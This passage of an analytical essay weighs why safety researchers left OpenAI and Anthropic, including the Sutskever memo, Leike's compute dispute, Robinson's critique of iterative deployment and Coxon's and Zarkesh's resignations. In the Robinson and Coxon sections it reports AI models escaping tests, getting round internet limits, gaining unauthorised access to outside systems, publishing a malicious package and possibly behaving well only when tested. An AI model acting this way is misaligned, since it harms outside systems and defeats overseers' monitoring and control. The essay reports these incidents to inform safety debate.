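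Richard Ngo's explanation was more cautious. He had been at OpenAI since 2021 and worked on AI governance under Miles Brundage. He resigned in November 2024, a month after Brundage left. Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* quotes his message to colleagues, in which he wrote that he had "a lot of unanswered questions about the events of the last twelve months". Those questions had made it harder for him to trust that his work there would benefit the world in the long term.

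Ngo did not say which events of those twelve months troubled him. The period began around the time of the dismissal, but it also included the exit agreements and the break-up of the Superalignment team. According to Data Center Dynamics, he wrote that "There was no single main driver of my decision" and that he had really enjoyed his time at the company. He also said he had gradually realised how much harder it was to contribute to the "go well" part of OpenAI's mission of making AGI go well.

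Ngo only narrowly counts as resigning over lost confidence. He accused nobody, and he found it harder to trust the effect of his own work. But his work could fail to benefit the world mainly because of what OpenAI did with it, which implies some doubt about the company. He also asked his colleagues to be clear about "when and how decisions actually serve the mission", which suggests he thought this was not always clear.

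He complained about missing information, and OpenAI could have provided more. He wrote eight months after the review ended. A fuller account of what the lawyers found might have reassured him or made him leave sooner.

### The specific allegations

More detailed accounts of Altman's conduct towards his colleagues and directors came out in 2025 and 2026. On 1 October 2025 Sutskever answered questions under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and a forum user later posted extracts as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* quotes a thread in which Farrow summarised one episode from the New Yorker investigation. The table lists the main acts alleged, along with the India test described earlier.

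| Alleged act | Who could confirm it | Source | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| In late 2022 Altman told the board that a safety panel had approved features of a coming model, when it had not approved the most controversial ones | Toner, who asked for the documentation | Hagey, March 2025; New Yorker, April 2026 | He may have misunderstood what the panel had approved |
| Altman did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India | A director, who heard of the test from an employee | Hagey, March 2025 | It is unclear when Altman learned of the test |
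| Altman lied to Murati about what Jason Kwon thought of the "DSB", apparently the deployment safety board | Murati and Kwon | Sutskever's deposition, October 2025 | Sutskever never asked Kwon |
| Altman told Sutskever and a colleague, Jakub, conflicting things about how the company would be run | Sutskever and Jakub | Sutskever's deposition, October 2025 | Altman may have been undecided |
| Altman subtly retaliated against Murati after she gave him critical feedback | Murati, and Diane Yoon, who attended meetings between them | Sutskever's deposition, October 2025 | Sutskever never asked Yoon |

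The first allegation is the strongest because Toner could compare what Altman had told the board with the panel's records, rather than rely on her impression of him. If those records survive, they could still confirm or refute her account. Because the episode concerns a safety review, it also shows how a complaint about candour can be a complaint about safety. Directors who cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them about a review have no practical way to enforce it.

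Altman may have made an innocent error, since a chief executive who hears that a panel has approved a model might assume that the approval covers every feature. One such error would be weak evidence of dishonesty. The India test makes this explanation less convincing, because there too the board reportedly lacked important information about a safety review, and in both cases a director had to learn it from someone other than Altman.

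Altman has mostly answered the accusations in general terms, as in his denial at the 2026 trial. He also gave the New Yorker several interviews on the record, but Pixel Envy's *The New Yorker Profiles Sam Altman* observes that he seemed unable to remember much when the reporters put the accusations to him. Forgetting a conversation from three or four years earlier is normal, but it leaves no competing account to test against the other person's.

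### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever's memo to the independent directors was 52 pages long. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. In his deposition, Sutskever said that this was clearly his view at the time and that he thought the right response was "Termination". He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever also wrote a similar memo criticising Brockman.

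Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever testified at trial that he had collected evidence for about a year. In his deposition, however, he said only that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and that "planning" was the wrong word because removal had not seemed feasible. He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The directors asked him for supporting screenshots only after they had begun discussing the matter with him.

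Most or all of those screenshots came from Murati. Under questioning by Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, Sutskever conceded that many of the stories came from her too. One was the memo's claim that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told Sutskever this, relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer. Sutskever never checked it with Lightcap. When Eddy asked why he had not spoken to the people named in the memo, he said, "It didn't occur to me."

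The dispute over the safety board concerned GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever said he did not know whether the model had gone through the board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had thought he knew, but only "through secondhand knowledge". He said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters. He said no when asked whether he had also learned facts that changed his view.

This weakens the memo considerably as independent evidence. Sutskever and Murati had talked about removing Altman for a long time, according to Reuters, and Sutskever "fully believed" what she told him. If Murati misunderstood Lightcap, her mistake passed to Sutskever and then to the directors, to whom it looked like something several senior people knew. Toner testified by video that Sutskever's approach to her was a starting point for the decision to dismiss Altman. The memo, Murati's complaints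 and part of the board's case should therefore count as overlapping evidence, not as three separate findings.

Some of the evidence does not depend on Murati. Altman spoke directly to Sutskever about running the company. Toner made her discovery about the safety panel in late 2022, well before the discussions of 2023. Amodei had written down his distrust before he left in 2020.

The memo also has an entry on the quarrel that drove Amodei out, in which Sutskever was on the other side. Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought these conditions unfair and blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting them. Amodei complained that Altman had made conflicting promises to him and his opponents. Both sides therefore said they could not get a straight answer from Altman. They had little reason to coordinate their stories, so their agreement is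 more persuasive than it would be between friends. But their shared complaint is that Altman avoided saying no to people, which a person can do out of weakness as well as deceit.

Murati and Sutskever also doubted whether Altman should lead the company to AGI. Fortune cites Karen Hao's reporting that Murati told staff in 2023 that she did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI". Sutskever reportedly said that Altman was not "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI". Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown* quotes the phrase "not conducive to safe AGI" from Sutskever's trial testimony. Kokotajlo and Saunders made the same kind of forecast when they resigned, and Murati and Sutskever were two of the people who had worked most closely with Altman.

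By 2025 Sutskever did not seem to expect another leader to be much better. He said in the deposition that whoever ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be "very good with the way of power", and that the choice will resemble one between politicians. He thought it would be very hard for a saint to reach that position. On this view, competition for the job favours people like Altman, so removing one of them would not change the kind of person who gets it.

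### The trial and the witnesses' interests

Much of this evidence became public through a lawsuit by Musk, who owns a competing AI company. He accused OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission and wanted the court to remove Altman. OpenAI called the case sour grapes. In court, Toner said no single event had caused Altman's dismissal. She described a "pattern of behavior" related to his "honesty and candor" and to his resistance to the board's oversight.

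Altman won the case without the court deciding whether that description was fair. On 18 May 2026 nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reported that they did not rule on the merits of his complaint. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it, according to Michigan Public (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that the jurors also did not decide OpenAI's argument that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire away its employees for a rival business.

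Sutskever's testimony can be reliable even though it came from a rival's lawsuit, because he had less reason than most witnesses to help Musk. He still held a financial interest in OpenAI that had risen in value since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Although he had his own company, Safe Superintelligence, announced in 2024, damage to OpenAI could also cost him money, and he stood by the charge of lying despite that risk. His admissions about second-hand evidence also support his reliability, since a witness who only wanted to hurt Altman would have been more reluctant to make them.

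OpenAI's lawyer spent more time on Toner's possible interests. In October 2023 Toner had published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever recalled, praised Anthropic. He thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director of OpenAI, and at one point he supported removing her from the board. On the weekend after Altman's dismissal, the directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever did not know which company had approached the other first. He remembered Dario and Daniela Amodei joining a call and expressing excitement, and Toner being the most supportive director. He was very unhappy about the idea, which soon failed because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

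The episode gives OpenAI a fair reason to ask whether a competitor's interests influenced what the directors did after the dismissal, but it does not show that those interests influenced the dismissal itself. Sutskever said that the proposal came afterwards and that he had heard only speculation about any earlier contact. The episode also doesn't affect the most specific allegation, because whether the safety panel had approved the features does not depend on what Toner thought of Anthropic.

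When the executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, Toner replied, in Sutskever's recollection, that this could be consistent with the company's mission. A nonprofit board set up to protect humanity could defend that position in principle. Sutskever thought it might be right in some extreme case but was "definitely" wrong in November 2023. Toner's reply helps explain why so many employees sided with Altman, since most of them would have lost their jobs if OpenAI were destroyed.

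### Sutskever's farewell

Sutskever asked OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman for persistent lying. In his farewell about six months later, he said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI and gave no hint of the accusation.

Even then, one commenter in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Ilya Sutskever has officially left OpenAI*, suggested that such messages are not very informative because people have incentives to say nice things about each other. Another replied that Sutskever could have said different nice things, or "just left out the bit about safety". That is a good reply, because Sutskever could have been polite by praising his colleagues' talent, but he chose to vouch for what he had doubted.

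He may have changed his mind over the winter. He later said he regretted his part in the attempt to remove Altman, but he explained his reversal as a way to save the company and has not said that he found the memo's central charge to be false. He may also have distrusted Altman and still believed that OpenAI's researchers would make AGI safe. Either way, his farewell left out a serious charge he had put in writing, and outsiders are unlikely to get stronger evidence that a warm exit statement can hide distrust.

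The memo still does not show that Sutskever resigned because he had lost confidence in OpenAI's leadership. When asked under oath why he left, he said that he had "a big new vision" which seemed more suitable for a new company. He may also have had reasons he did not give.

### What the people who left in 2024 could have known

Saunders left OpenAI in February 2024, before the review was finished. Kokotajlo left in April, by which time he could have read its summary. At that point the official record on Altman's candour consisted of the board's one-sentence charge, without examples, and a law firm's finding that trust had broken down. Neither man could have worked out from these documents alone whether Altman had lied to the board.

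They could also draw on what they had seen and heard at work. Kokotajlo had talked with Altman about a pivot to safety and had heard about the India test. Saunders had argued with executives about the most dangerous models. Hao reports that Murati, OpenAI's second most prominent executive, shared her doubts about Altman with staff in 2023. If so, some safety researchers may have known about them, but nobody has established which ones did.

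There is no sign that Saunders, Kokotajlo or Ngo had read Sutskever's memo, and Hagey's account of the episode with the safety panel appeared only in March 2025, after all three had left. This later evidence makes it more likely that they were right to distrust Altman, but it cannot show that they had good enough reasons when they left, because they did not have it then. Lawfare saw the departures themselves as evidence. It argued that in November 2023 one could perhaps still read the dismissal as the kind of corporate politics that could happen at any company, but that the resignations of 2024 made this harder. However, several of the people who resigned were partly reacting to the dismissal, so counting their reaction as fresh support for it would count the same event twice.

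Ngo was the last to leave and knew more than the others, including how OpenAI had used its exit agreements, but he still had his questions. The most detailed answers so far came eleven months later, in Sutskever's deposition for a lawsuit about OpenAI's nonprofit status.

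## Jan Leike, Zoë Hitzig and David Robinson: criticism of priorities, incentives and culture

Sutskever's memo concerned Altman's honesty, a complaint that a more candid chief executive would have addressed. Jan Leike, Zoë Hitzig and David Robinson left OpenAI with complaints about its priorities, incentives and culture. None of the three gave a leader's dishonesty as a reason for leaving, though people often count them among those who stopped trusting its leaders.

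One way to distinguish the complaints is by whether new leaders would have resolved them or given in to the same pressures from the company and its market.

### Leike and the promised computing power

Leike, who had led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, explained his May 2024 resignation in a thread on X. According to Fast Company Middle East's *Former OpenAI leader blasts company for ignoring ‘safety culture’*, he called leaving "one of the hardest things I have ever done" because the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people was so urgent. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, quote his statement that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

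Leike's long disagreement with the leadership over priorities does not imply that anyone was dishonest, since sincere people can disagree about how to divide a company's limited staff and computing power. Disagreement alone was apparently enough to make him leave, though it had not been for Amodei.

When OpenAI announced Leike's team in July 2023, it promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the team's research problem over the next four years, a commitment that could be checked against its records. Leike wrote in his thread that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that its research was becoming harder to do. A few days later Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received the promised share and that the leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests.

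Those sources were anonymous, and OpenAI has published no figures to settle the matter. The wording of its promise also gives the company some defense. Suppose it had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. It then owed the team 20 units over four years, or about 4 by May 2024 at an even pace. If the company's total supply had meanwhile doubled to 200 units, those 4 would have been 2% of it. OpenAI could then have said it was on schedule, even though a researcher who remembered the 20% figure would have felt severely short of computing power.

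That defence would be stronger if OpenAI had kept the team. On the day of Leike's thread, Bloomberg reported that the company had dissolved it and would fold its work into broader research, as Goldman and Kahn recount. There is a case for putting alignment researchers next to the people who build the models, but once the team was gone, it became much harder to tell whether the work ever received the rest of the computing power. That August, Fortune (2024) listed John Schulman, the co-founder who had taken over responsibility for alignment, among the departures.

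Altman replied on X that he appreciated Leike's work, and that Leike was right that OpenAI had much more to do and was committed to doing it. The next day Brockman posted a longer reply, which he and Altman both signed. They wrote that OpenAI had raised awareness of AGI's risks and laid the foundations for releasing capable systems safely, and that it would accept release delays where safety required them. They added that nobody had a proven playbook for reaching AGI, and that practical experience could help show how to proceed. Altman came close to conceding Leike's general point, so it is odd that neither reply mentioned the 20%, the one specific commitment at issue.

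New leaders could have answered Leike's complaint more easily than the other two. They could have approved his requests and moved staff from products to safety without changing OpenAI's structure. He joined Anthropic before the end of May to continue the same kind of research, so he evidently thought a company in the same race could do better under different leaders. But he did not ask for Altman's removal. He ended his thread by telling OpenAI's employees that they could "ship" the cultural change the company needed, which implies he thought they could do so under their existing leaders.

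Others doubted that a change of leadership would have been enough. Daniel Newman, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told Fortune that month that there was "something endemic inside of OpenAI", a culture that had grown out of "super-hyper-growth". A new leader would have inherited that culture and customers waiting for the next product.

Leike's thread therefore shows that he had lost confidence in the leaders' judgment about priorities. If OpenAI did break the promise, that could also be a reason to doubt their integrity, but he did not publicly question it.

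### Hitzig and the advertising business

Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, announced her resignation on 11 February 2026 in a New York Times essay called "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit." OpenAI had just started testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She did not think advertising was wrong in itself, and she accepted that AI is expensive to run.

Hitzig worried about what an advertising business would do to the company. According to Tech Brew (2026), she wrote that users had given the chatbot an unprecedented "archive of human candor". People confide in it about their health and relationships, and advertisers value that information. A company funded by subscriptions gives up little by not using it. When the company depends on advertising, however, rules that protect users also reduce its revenue, and some of its staff will have revenue targets to meet.

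OpenAI says that it labels the advertisements, that they do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and that it keeps conversations private from advertisers. Hitzig expected the first advertisements to follow these rules but feared that later ones would not, because OpenAI was "building an economic engine" that would give it strong reasons to override its own principles. As a precedent, she cited Facebook, which had promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes, and later abandoned the votes.

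Hitzig's criticism is almost entirely about incentives, not character. Its weakness is that one precedent shows only that such promises can weaken over time. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to keep its rules, because users who suspect that a sponsor has shaped an answer can switch to another chatbot. That reason is weaker if users can't detect the influence, which might be very hard to see in a fluent, personalised answer. Her forecast is easier to test than one about AGI, because anyone can compare OpenAI's advertising rules from one year to the next. Checking whether the company obeys them, however, would take access to its systems.

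According to longform.social, Altman said in 2024 "I hate ads" and called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling", because people would have to work out who was paying to influence them. A hostile reader will conclude that he never meant it. But if he did mean it, his company adopted advertising even though its chief executive disliked it, as one would expect from Hitzig's argument.

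Even a well-meaning new chief executive would therefore probably not have satisfied her if OpenAI still had the same costs to cover. She proposed remedies that the existing leaders could adopt and that would bind whoever was in charge. OpenAI could use its income from businesses to pay for free users, give an independent body binding power over how it uses personal data, or place the data in a trust with a legal duty to the users.

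Hitzig's resignation fits this subject less closely than the others because she was writing about advertising rather than the control of AGI. A company that gives up a privacy rule for revenue might give up a safety rule too, but a catastrophe would also hurt the company, whereas weaker privacy may hurt only its users.

### Robinson and trial and error

The Atlantic published Robinson's essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", on 3 October 2026, the week he resigned after three and a half years at the company. The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that he oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, the policy whose first draft Saunders had fought to strengthen. Outsiders relied largely on documents written by Robinson's team to learn how OpenAI had tested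 a model.

Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* describes Robinson, who was not a programmer or data scientist, as the conduit between the teams building the models and the interested public. It says that he arrived in 2023 sceptical of both AI triumphalism and predictions of doom. After three years at OpenAI, he could no longer rule out the arguments for catastrophic risk. His verdict on the company is therefore harder than Kokotajlo's to dismiss as the product of alarming forecasts.

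Robinson criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, watches for problems and strengthens its safeguards in response. He told NPR's Scott Simon, in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), that this had worked well for chatbots. But the method depends on learning from failures. CursDeGuvernare's *Un angajat OpenAI responsabil de siguranța chatboților demisionează* reports that he wrote that it guarantees periodic failures by its nature, and that their scale grows as the systems become more capable.

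If each launch carries a 2% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one in 12 launches is about 22%. A company can accept that risk if the worst outcome is an offensive answer that it corrects the next day, but not if a failure might be irreversible, because it could not then apply the lesson to a later version.

Robinson cited two incidents at OpenAI. In July, its agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. After OpenAI tightened its security, a model in training got around the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but did not shut the model down, and staff took two and a half hours to stop the run, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of Robinson's essay. He added that Anthropic had admitted to switching off its own safeguards by mistake.

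The second incident is more telling because it came after a repair, which supports his claim that OpenAI's fixes were lagging behind its models' abilities. Neither incident shows that other industries' methods would have worked better.

Robinson wanted AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He said he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft in the air or keeping reactors from melting down. He wrote, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*).

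The comparison with nuclear plants is fair for monitors and off switches but less useful for the models themselves, because a reactor does not behave differently when an inspector is present. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* notes Robinson's worry that the latest models may recognise a safety test and perform well only while it lasts. He asked for new science, before anyone builds significantly more capable systems, to ensure that models will make safe choices when nobody is looking.

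### Why he did not stay

Playtech's *Un lider OpenAI pleacă după 3 ani și jumătate* reports that Robinson could have stayed to push for major changes in staff and culture, but that he and his colleagues were always absorbed in their current projects. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* says that he thought such a shift nearly impossible at the pace they were working. He concluded that some of the pressure for safety had to come from outside the companies.

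He told Ezra Klein in an interview that OpenAI had kept training and deploying dangerous models while publishing warnings about them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026). He complained that the warnings, many of them in reports he had overseen, did too little to change what the company did next.

OpenAI's statement that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary was part of a longer reply to the essay. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, also said that the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and listed work on outside evaluation, real-time monitoring, and security in its research and testing environments. Recent evidence supported the company's reply. Constantin notes that in the week of the essay, OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model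 failed the company's own safety tests. That costly decision shows that OpenAI cared about more than its next launch.

The reply does not fully answer Robinson's argument. The incidents he cited happened during testing and training, so holding back a release would not have prevented them. A pause in training could have, but OpenAI paused after its models had misbehaved, and finding a problem and then responding to it is the method he was criticising. His argument would be weaker if OpenAI could show that it had delayed a training run because a safeguard was not ready, before anything went wrong.

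### Whether new leaders would have helped at OpenAI in 2026

Robinson made it clear that he was not attacking individuals, writing that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices". CursDeGuvernare contrasts this with the many reports of former colleagues losing trust in Altman, and says that Robinson describes a culture common to Silicon Valley. Robinson thought the situation called for a humility that does not come naturally to people "who have succeeded through their extreme confidence", as quoted in Mint. A board looking for a new chief executive in the technology industry would mostly find more people of that kind. Someone who had run safety at an airline might be different, but only if the company let that person delay launches.

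Events that summer give his view some support. Infobae reports that hundreds of OpenAI employees signed an open letter in July asking the government for regulation to slow AI development, and in September Altman wrote that the industry needed to pace itself. Yet Robinson described the work inside OpenAI as frenetic. If the pace does not drop even when staff and the chief executive say they want to slow down, another chief executive who says the same may not change much. But Altman made his statement only about three weeks before the essay came out, which is a short time to slow a large company.

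There is also evidence that particular people mattered. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) report in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* that two employees emailed top executives months before the attacks, warning that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The New York Times saw the messages, which makes this stronger evidence than most of the private conversations in Altman's case. The executives put the schedule first despite a specific warning, and different executives might not have.

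Employees told the newspaper that Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. If they are right, replacing Altman alone would have left the same people making those decisions.

Kokotajlo told the same reporters that this was "in some sense" a problem specific to OpenAI, which seemed to have had very bad security and sloppy training practices. OpenAI has the largest number of known incidents, but Frenkel and colleagues report that Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked outside systems. Those companies have different leaders, so OpenAI's leadership cannot explain their incidents, though it may explain why OpenAI had more.

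In his essay, Robinson wanted to look "deeper than specific rules or new laws" for a remedy, as quoted by Business Today, but a week later he told NPR that government could make redundancy an expectation. The two positions are compatible, because a regulator can require a second safeguard behind the first even if it cannot make anyone humble. Such a legal requirement would also apply to OpenAI's next leaders.

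## Jacob Coxon and Shaya Zarkesh: two resignations from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon and Shaya Zarkesh quit Anthropic within a few weeks of each other in the late summer of 2026. Both worried about what competition does to people who care about safety, but neither accused Anthropic's leaders of lying or of not caring about it. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI because they distrusted its leaders, so these resignations suggest that OpenAI's problems did not come only from the people leading it.

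### Coxon's charge

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He started at OpenAI, where he was a core contributor to GPT-4o, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. He moved to Anthropic in 2026 because it was known for its safety work, he told the Wall Street Journal in an interview quoted in Queally's *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI ‘Could Kill Us All’*.

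On 8 September Coxon announced his resignation in a thread of seven posts on X, writing that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human intelligence. He feared that the labs would reach it through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he told CNN, "Right now there's no risk of extinction". But he told the Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

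Coxon explained the two companies' behaviour differently. He wrote that "many" at OpenAI had not taken in the stakes, which leaves room for exceptions such as Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents there. The Free Press Journal reports that Williams put the risk of human extinction at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. At Anthropic, in Coxon's account, people understand the stakes but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves, despite the risk".

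This implies that understanding the danger would not be enough to make OpenAI safe. If everyone at OpenAI saw the stakes as clearly as Anthropic's staff do, they might join the race for the same reasons as Anthropic.

Coxon was much kinder to Anthropic in interviews than in his thread. According to *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026), he told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI and that he did not believe it was cutting corners on safety. This is compatible with his statement that "Neither company is acting responsibly", because he objected to the race itself, and a company can be more careful than its competitors but still irresponsible for racing. He called entering the race "a hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch "from a private company's Slack".

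Fortune (2026) complained that he had not answered the most essential question, what anyone should do about the danger. The complaint is only partly fair, because in his thread he suggested agreements between American labs to pace their work, and perhaps a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He also told WIRED that Anthropic and OpenAI could start by agreeing on limits to recursive self-improvement, with international agreements to follow. But he did not explain in the thread how to make an unwilling company or country comply, and he doubted that the world was on track to prevent a global race.

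### What he had seen at Anthropic

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was afraid that it would. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners", he said, or "skip steps in the oversight process".

He had also been at Anthropic for only four months, a short time to judge how a company behaves under pressure, and had moved from pretraining to safety research a week before he resigned. He must have joined around May, after the company withdrew its pledge to pause, so he could truthfully say he had seen no compromise even if the withdrawal was one.

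His ranking of the companies has some outside support. Gonzales reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, gave Anthropic a C+, the best overall grade in its summer 2026 safety index. OpenAI got a C, and both got a D+ for existential safety. The gap is smaller than "far and away" suggests, though the index assesses policies, governance and disclosures, while Coxon was comparing two workplaces he knew. The index also considered evidence only up to 3 June, before either company had disclosed that summer's break-ins.

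Anthropic's part in those break-ins is the best evidence that it could be careless. On 9 September, the day after Coxon's thread, it published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The company had mistakenly connected its cybersecurity tests to the open internet. In one incident, a model uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic had first said the models seemed to believe the outside systems were part of the test. It now said that claim was too strong and that it had found signs of biased reasoning and recklessness in the models.

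The company found the fourth incident itself, then searched about 481 million transcripts for others as serious and reported none, which is a considerable effort to uncover its own failures. The incidents show that good intentions did not prevent a basic mistake in setting up a test. But they are weak support for Coxon's forecast, because nothing in Gonzales's account suggests that hurrying to beat a rival caused the mistake.

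In a letter to Amodei on 2 September, Congressman Greg Casar called Anthropic's answers to his questions about the July disclosures "insufficient" (Rep. Casar's office, 2026). He wrote that the company had not released the logs he asked for, or said how often in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised container. Casar was not neutral, since he and Bernie Sanders were proposing to suspend AI development, but his complaint is easier to check than a forecast because anyone with both sides of the correspondence can compare his questions with Anthropic's answers.

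### What he gave up and what he kept

Anthropic employees' equity begins to vest after six months, and Coxon left after four, so he received none. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he told Axios. He was answering a common suspicion that AI researchers talk about extinction to make their companies' products sound powerful. He had already written in his thread that the fear was "not a marketing stunt".

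He still owned equity in OpenAI, so in principle he could profit if his criticism of Anthropic helped its competitor. But he criticised OpenAI more harshly, and the slowdown he wanted would probably have lowered both companies' valuations. The equity matters more for judging how much he sacrificed. He had worked at OpenAI for most of his career, and his remaining stake there may have made it easier to give up his stake in Anthropic. The Free Press Journal reports that the money barely counted in his decision. His sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere, though less striking than Kokotajlo's willingness to risk at least 85% of his family's net worth.

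### The replies from Anthropic

Coxon wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers phrased this more mildly in the press than in private. The second claim was the closest he came to questioning anyone's candour, and he did not name anyone.

Two senior colleagues publicly confirmed the fear. Evan Hubinger, who gave the estimate of more than 10% in his reply, added that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was "not clearly on track to", according to NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*. In a follow-up post quoted by Common Dreams, he said that the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which he said was happening faster than Anthropic had expected.

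Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, replied in a personal capacity. According to Nolan, he wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He also wrote that existing techniques could "nudge AIs towards better behavior" but not align them reliably, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

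Both men very likely meant what they said, since they had good reason not to say such things about an employer preparing to sell shares to the public. Their estimates may still be inaccurate, because nobody can measure the probability of an unprecedented event, and people who fear AI may be more likely to choose a job in alignment. People outside Anthropic shared the worry. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced systems.

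Neither reply endorsed Coxon's verdict that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly. Hubinger agreed about the danger but stayed at Anthropic. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes the two as differing over whether one argument was a good enough reason to keep working there, namely that a lab that stops alone hands the lead to whoever worries least.

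Coxon attributed Anthropic's part in the race to a moral belief. Marks also mentioned money, a motive that Coxon's thread did not give. Anthropic was then hoping to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. If commercial pressure is an independent cause, a truce based on trust between the labs would not remove it, because investors would still want growth.

In *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, Huamani (2026) reports that Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment, and notes that it had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". The Next Web also wrote that the company had not responded. Gonzales, however, reports that Anthropic told WIRED it had consistently acknowledged both the benefits and the dangers of AI, and pointed to its research on how models reach their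 decisions. Anthropic has also argued for legally enforceable ways for competing companies to coordinate, which largely matches Coxon's view. It did not explain why it should keep racing until such a system exists, but it had given its reasons in February, when it dropped the pledge.

### Zarkesh's argument

Zarkesh had been at Anthropic much longer than Coxon. He joined in October 2024, worked on training models to operate computers, and later led a team that built research infrastructure. In his open letter, dated 26 November 2026, he explains how a company of altruists could end up doing harm. His argument runs roughly as follows, though he does not number the steps.

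1. Anthropic's leaders and staff believe that they are likelier than their competitors to handle AGI well.
2. Keeping Anthropic ahead is therefore a moral aim as well as a commercial one.
3. A safety commitment that would cost Anthropic its position then has a moral price.
4. Over the years, commitments of that kind give way.
5. The whole case depends on competitors being worse, so the company has a reason to keep thinking badly of them, and this makes it harder to reach the agreements that would let everyone slow down.

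None of these steps requires greed or dishonesty. Zarkesh says Amodei has good motives and calls the company's founding premise sincere. The second step follows from the first if being careful makes a winner safer, and the third follows from the second. The fourth is a claim about what Anthropic did. The fifth is partly a claim about psychology, and Zarkesh applies it to himself. He found it "deeply unsettling" to think that work he had been proud of might have made the world worse, and says he didn't realize how motivated his own reasoning was until he left.

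People who leave can also have motives of this kind. Someone who has given up a good job has a reason to believe that the job was harmful. Zarkesh spent the following three months in hundreds of conversations with employees at other labs, people in AI safety and journalists, and became more convinced of his reservations. He may have escaped one group's biases and picked up some of another's. His letter is quite generous to Anthropic, which makes bias less of a concern, but the possibility is still a reason to consider his examples separately from his account of how he changed his mind.

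### The pledge to pause

The most important example is from February 2026, when Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy to remove the pledge to pause. According to The Straits Times, the company argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and make it less safe.

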